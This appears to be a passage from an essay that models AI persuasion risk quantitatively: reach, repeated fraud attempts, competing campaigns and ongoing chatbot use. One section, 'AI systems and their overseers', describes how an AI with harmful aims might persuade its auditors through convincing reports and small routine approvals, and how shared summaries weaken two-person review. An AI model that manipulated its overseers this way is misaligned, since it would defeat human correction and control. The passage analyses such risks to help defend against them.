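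Suppose a typical message reaches 10,000 people and changes the minds of 1% of them, or 100 people. A message twice as persuasive would change 200 minds. The typical message would change 5,000 if it reached 50 times as many people.

The measured effects mostly fit this argument. The best campaign advertisements are about twice as persuasive as typical ones, and AI moved opinions about three times as far as random laypeople did. The biased assistant in the earlier example affects each person a twentieth as much as the texting chatbot does, but its users outnumber the chatbot's conversations by about 30,000 to 60,000 times.

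Persuasiveness varies much more between subjects than between messages. Campaign contact moved votes on ballot measures by 3.2 percentage points, about 25 times its average effect on votes for candidates in general elections. The estimate for candidates is so uncertain that the true ratio could be very different. Still, a persuader who can choose the subject would probably gain more by picking an obscure policy than by writing a better message about a famous candidate. A biased assistant may therefore be most dangerous on subjects that get little news coverage, where other people are also less likely to notice the bias.

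Counts of the people reached can also be misleading if they include people who never see the argument, such as anyone in the covert group of the eight-week experiment who never mentioned the policy. And reaching many people adds little when the outcome depends on one particular person.

### Many attempts on selected targets

A fraudster, or a spy who wants to get into an organisation, may need only one person to give in. If each of *n* people yields with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is:

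**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If an attacker targets 200 people and has an independent 1% chance of success with each, the chance of at least one success is about 87%. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a limited supply of human workers has held back scams and coercive campaigns against individuals. AI could therefore make these attacks more dangerous by allowing more attempts, even if each attempt is no more convincing than a human's.

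But the targets may not be independent. In each of the following invented cases, the first attempt has an average chance of 1%.

| Case | Chance that at least one of 200 people yields |
|---|---|
| Everyone independently has a 1% chance | 87% |
| There is a 50% chance that a shared safeguard stops every attempt, and otherwise each person has a 2% chance | 49% |
| Each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance that the target warns everyone else, which ends the attack | 17% |
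| Four people each have a 50% chance, and the other 196 would never yield | 94% |

A shared safeguard could be a rule that staff must confirm any unusual request by phone. Warnings reduce the attacker's chances even more in this example, although they don't make any individual harder to fool. Warnings are more likely to spread within one company than among fraud victims who have never met, so independence is a better assumption for mass fraud than for an attack on one workplace. The last case is worse than the first because the attacker needs only a few very vulnerable people and doesn't have to know in advance who they are.

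We can't estimate the 1% from experiments on political opinions. An average shift of 10 scale points doesn't show how many people would send a stranger their savings or share a password. It could come from small changes in nearly everyone, with nobody willing to do either.

If the chance per person is 0.1% instead of 1%, the chance that at least one of 200 independent targets gives in falls from 87% to 18%, and at 0.01% it falls to 2%. Simulated attacks on people who resemble the real targets would be better evidence, but measuring a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500 simulated attacks.

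### AI systems and their overseers

Hackenburg and colleagues also mention the risk that an AI with harmful aims could persuade its auditors. Auditors read the system's output as part of their job, so the inattention that protects most voters from chatbots would not protect them. In that respect, they are more like paid survey participants than like people who receive a campaign text.

People's difficulty in recognising false claims may also affect oversight. In the expert-persuader study, participants felt they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims, as much as from accurate ones. An overseer who judges a report by how informative it feels could make the same mistake. But overseers can often check claims against logs or test results, which the participants could not do.

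Expertise probably helps overseers resist persuasion, though perhaps not very much. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 scale points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. These figures cover only AI's lead, not its whole effect, and knowing about an issue such as the state pension is very different from knowing how to audit an AI system. Overseers also know that the system may be trying to influence them. In the experiments with warnings and disclosure, that kind of knowledge reduced persuasion by a quarter to a half.

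The effect of repeated contact is harder to predict, because overseers may learn a system's usual errors or come to rely on it. A chatbot that misleads people doesn't necessarily lose their trust, at least before they find out. Costello and colleagues found that participants who heard a chatbot argue for a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative and collaborative than those who heard the case against one, and also reported more trust in AI.

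A field experiment with human persuaders suggests that trust makes influence stronger. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) studied people who followed particular creators during the 2024 US elections and had incentives to do well in quizzes on the content. The effects on participants' politics were larger among those who trusted their creator more and felt more connected to them. These participants did not watch more than the others, so extra exposure probably doesn't explain the difference. However, participants rated the creators after watching them, and being persuaded may have improved the ratings. When the researchers used ratings predicted from what they knew about participants beforehand, the results were similar but less precise.

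The stakes are also very different, so donating £1 is a poor guide to whether an engineer would disable a safeguard, which could end their career. But much of an overseer's work consists of small decisions, such as closing an alert or approving a routine change. The experiments are more relevant to those decisions, and an AI might be able to cause harm through a series of them without making an alarming request.

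Organisations can require two people to approve a dangerous step, but this works best if they judge it separately. In the earlier example, an AI with a 2% chance of persuading each of two people had a 0.04% chance of persuading both. If both read the same persuasive report, and the second approves half the time when the first has, the chance rises to 1%, 25 times as high. Giving the second reviewer the raw evidence instead of the AI's summary would make their judgements more independent.

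### Competing persuaders

If two equally effective campaigns text the same voters, their effects on the vote margin roughly cancel. If one campaign's chatbot persuades 20% of the people it talks with and the other's persuades 15%, the first campaign gains a net 85 to 170 people when each side holds 1,700 to 3,400 conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides use the best models, the companies supplying them can still influence the outcome by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

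Equal campaigns can also change the electorate without changing the result. If chatbots weaken opinions but do not strengthen them, two campaigns that each use chatbots to talk to the other's supporters could leave both groups less sure of their views. This could be good or bad, depending on whether those views were right.

Competition for attention could also reduce everyone's reach. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a nonprofit that works with Democrats, told Javaid that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. If more AI texting halved the reply rate, every result in the texting example would also be halved.

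Fraudsters and biased assistants face less competition. A victim may not tell anyone about a scam until the money has gone, and someone who uses only one assistant may never see how another would have answered. An organisation that oversees an AI can create competition, for instance by having an unrelated system check the AI's reports for errors.

### Better models and more time with chatbots

A better model would not make the texting campaign effective unless it also kept more people engaged. Even if the chatbot persuaded everyone who stayed engaged, that would be only 1,700 to 3,400 people, or at most 0.34% of those who received a text. Better models may well keep more people engaged. If everyone who replied stayed engaged, a chatbot with the original 20-point effect would persuade 3,400 people.

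Persuasive skill matters more when the audience is already listening. If a better model doubled the chance of persuading each selected target from 0.1% to 0.2%, the chance of at least one success among 200 independent targets would rise from 18% to 33%. For a single overseer who has to read the AI's reports, doubling the chance of persuasion doubles the risk.

If people spent more time with chatbots, the chatbots would have more opportunities to persuade them. Chen and colleagues (2025) expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users form one-sided relationships with them and come to trust them, but their experiments tested only single conversations. Even if trust didn't grow, repeated conversations could make up for the fading of each conversation's effect.

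Suppose a chatbot talks with the same people every month. Each conversation persuades 20% of those who are not already persuaded, and 40% of the people who are persuaded stay persuaded until the next conversation. The share persuaded would level off at about 29% just after each conversation and 12% just before the next, compared with 20% just after a single conversation and 8% a month later. The 29% and 12% figures are probably too high, because people who resisted the first conversation are likely to be harder to persuade in later ones.
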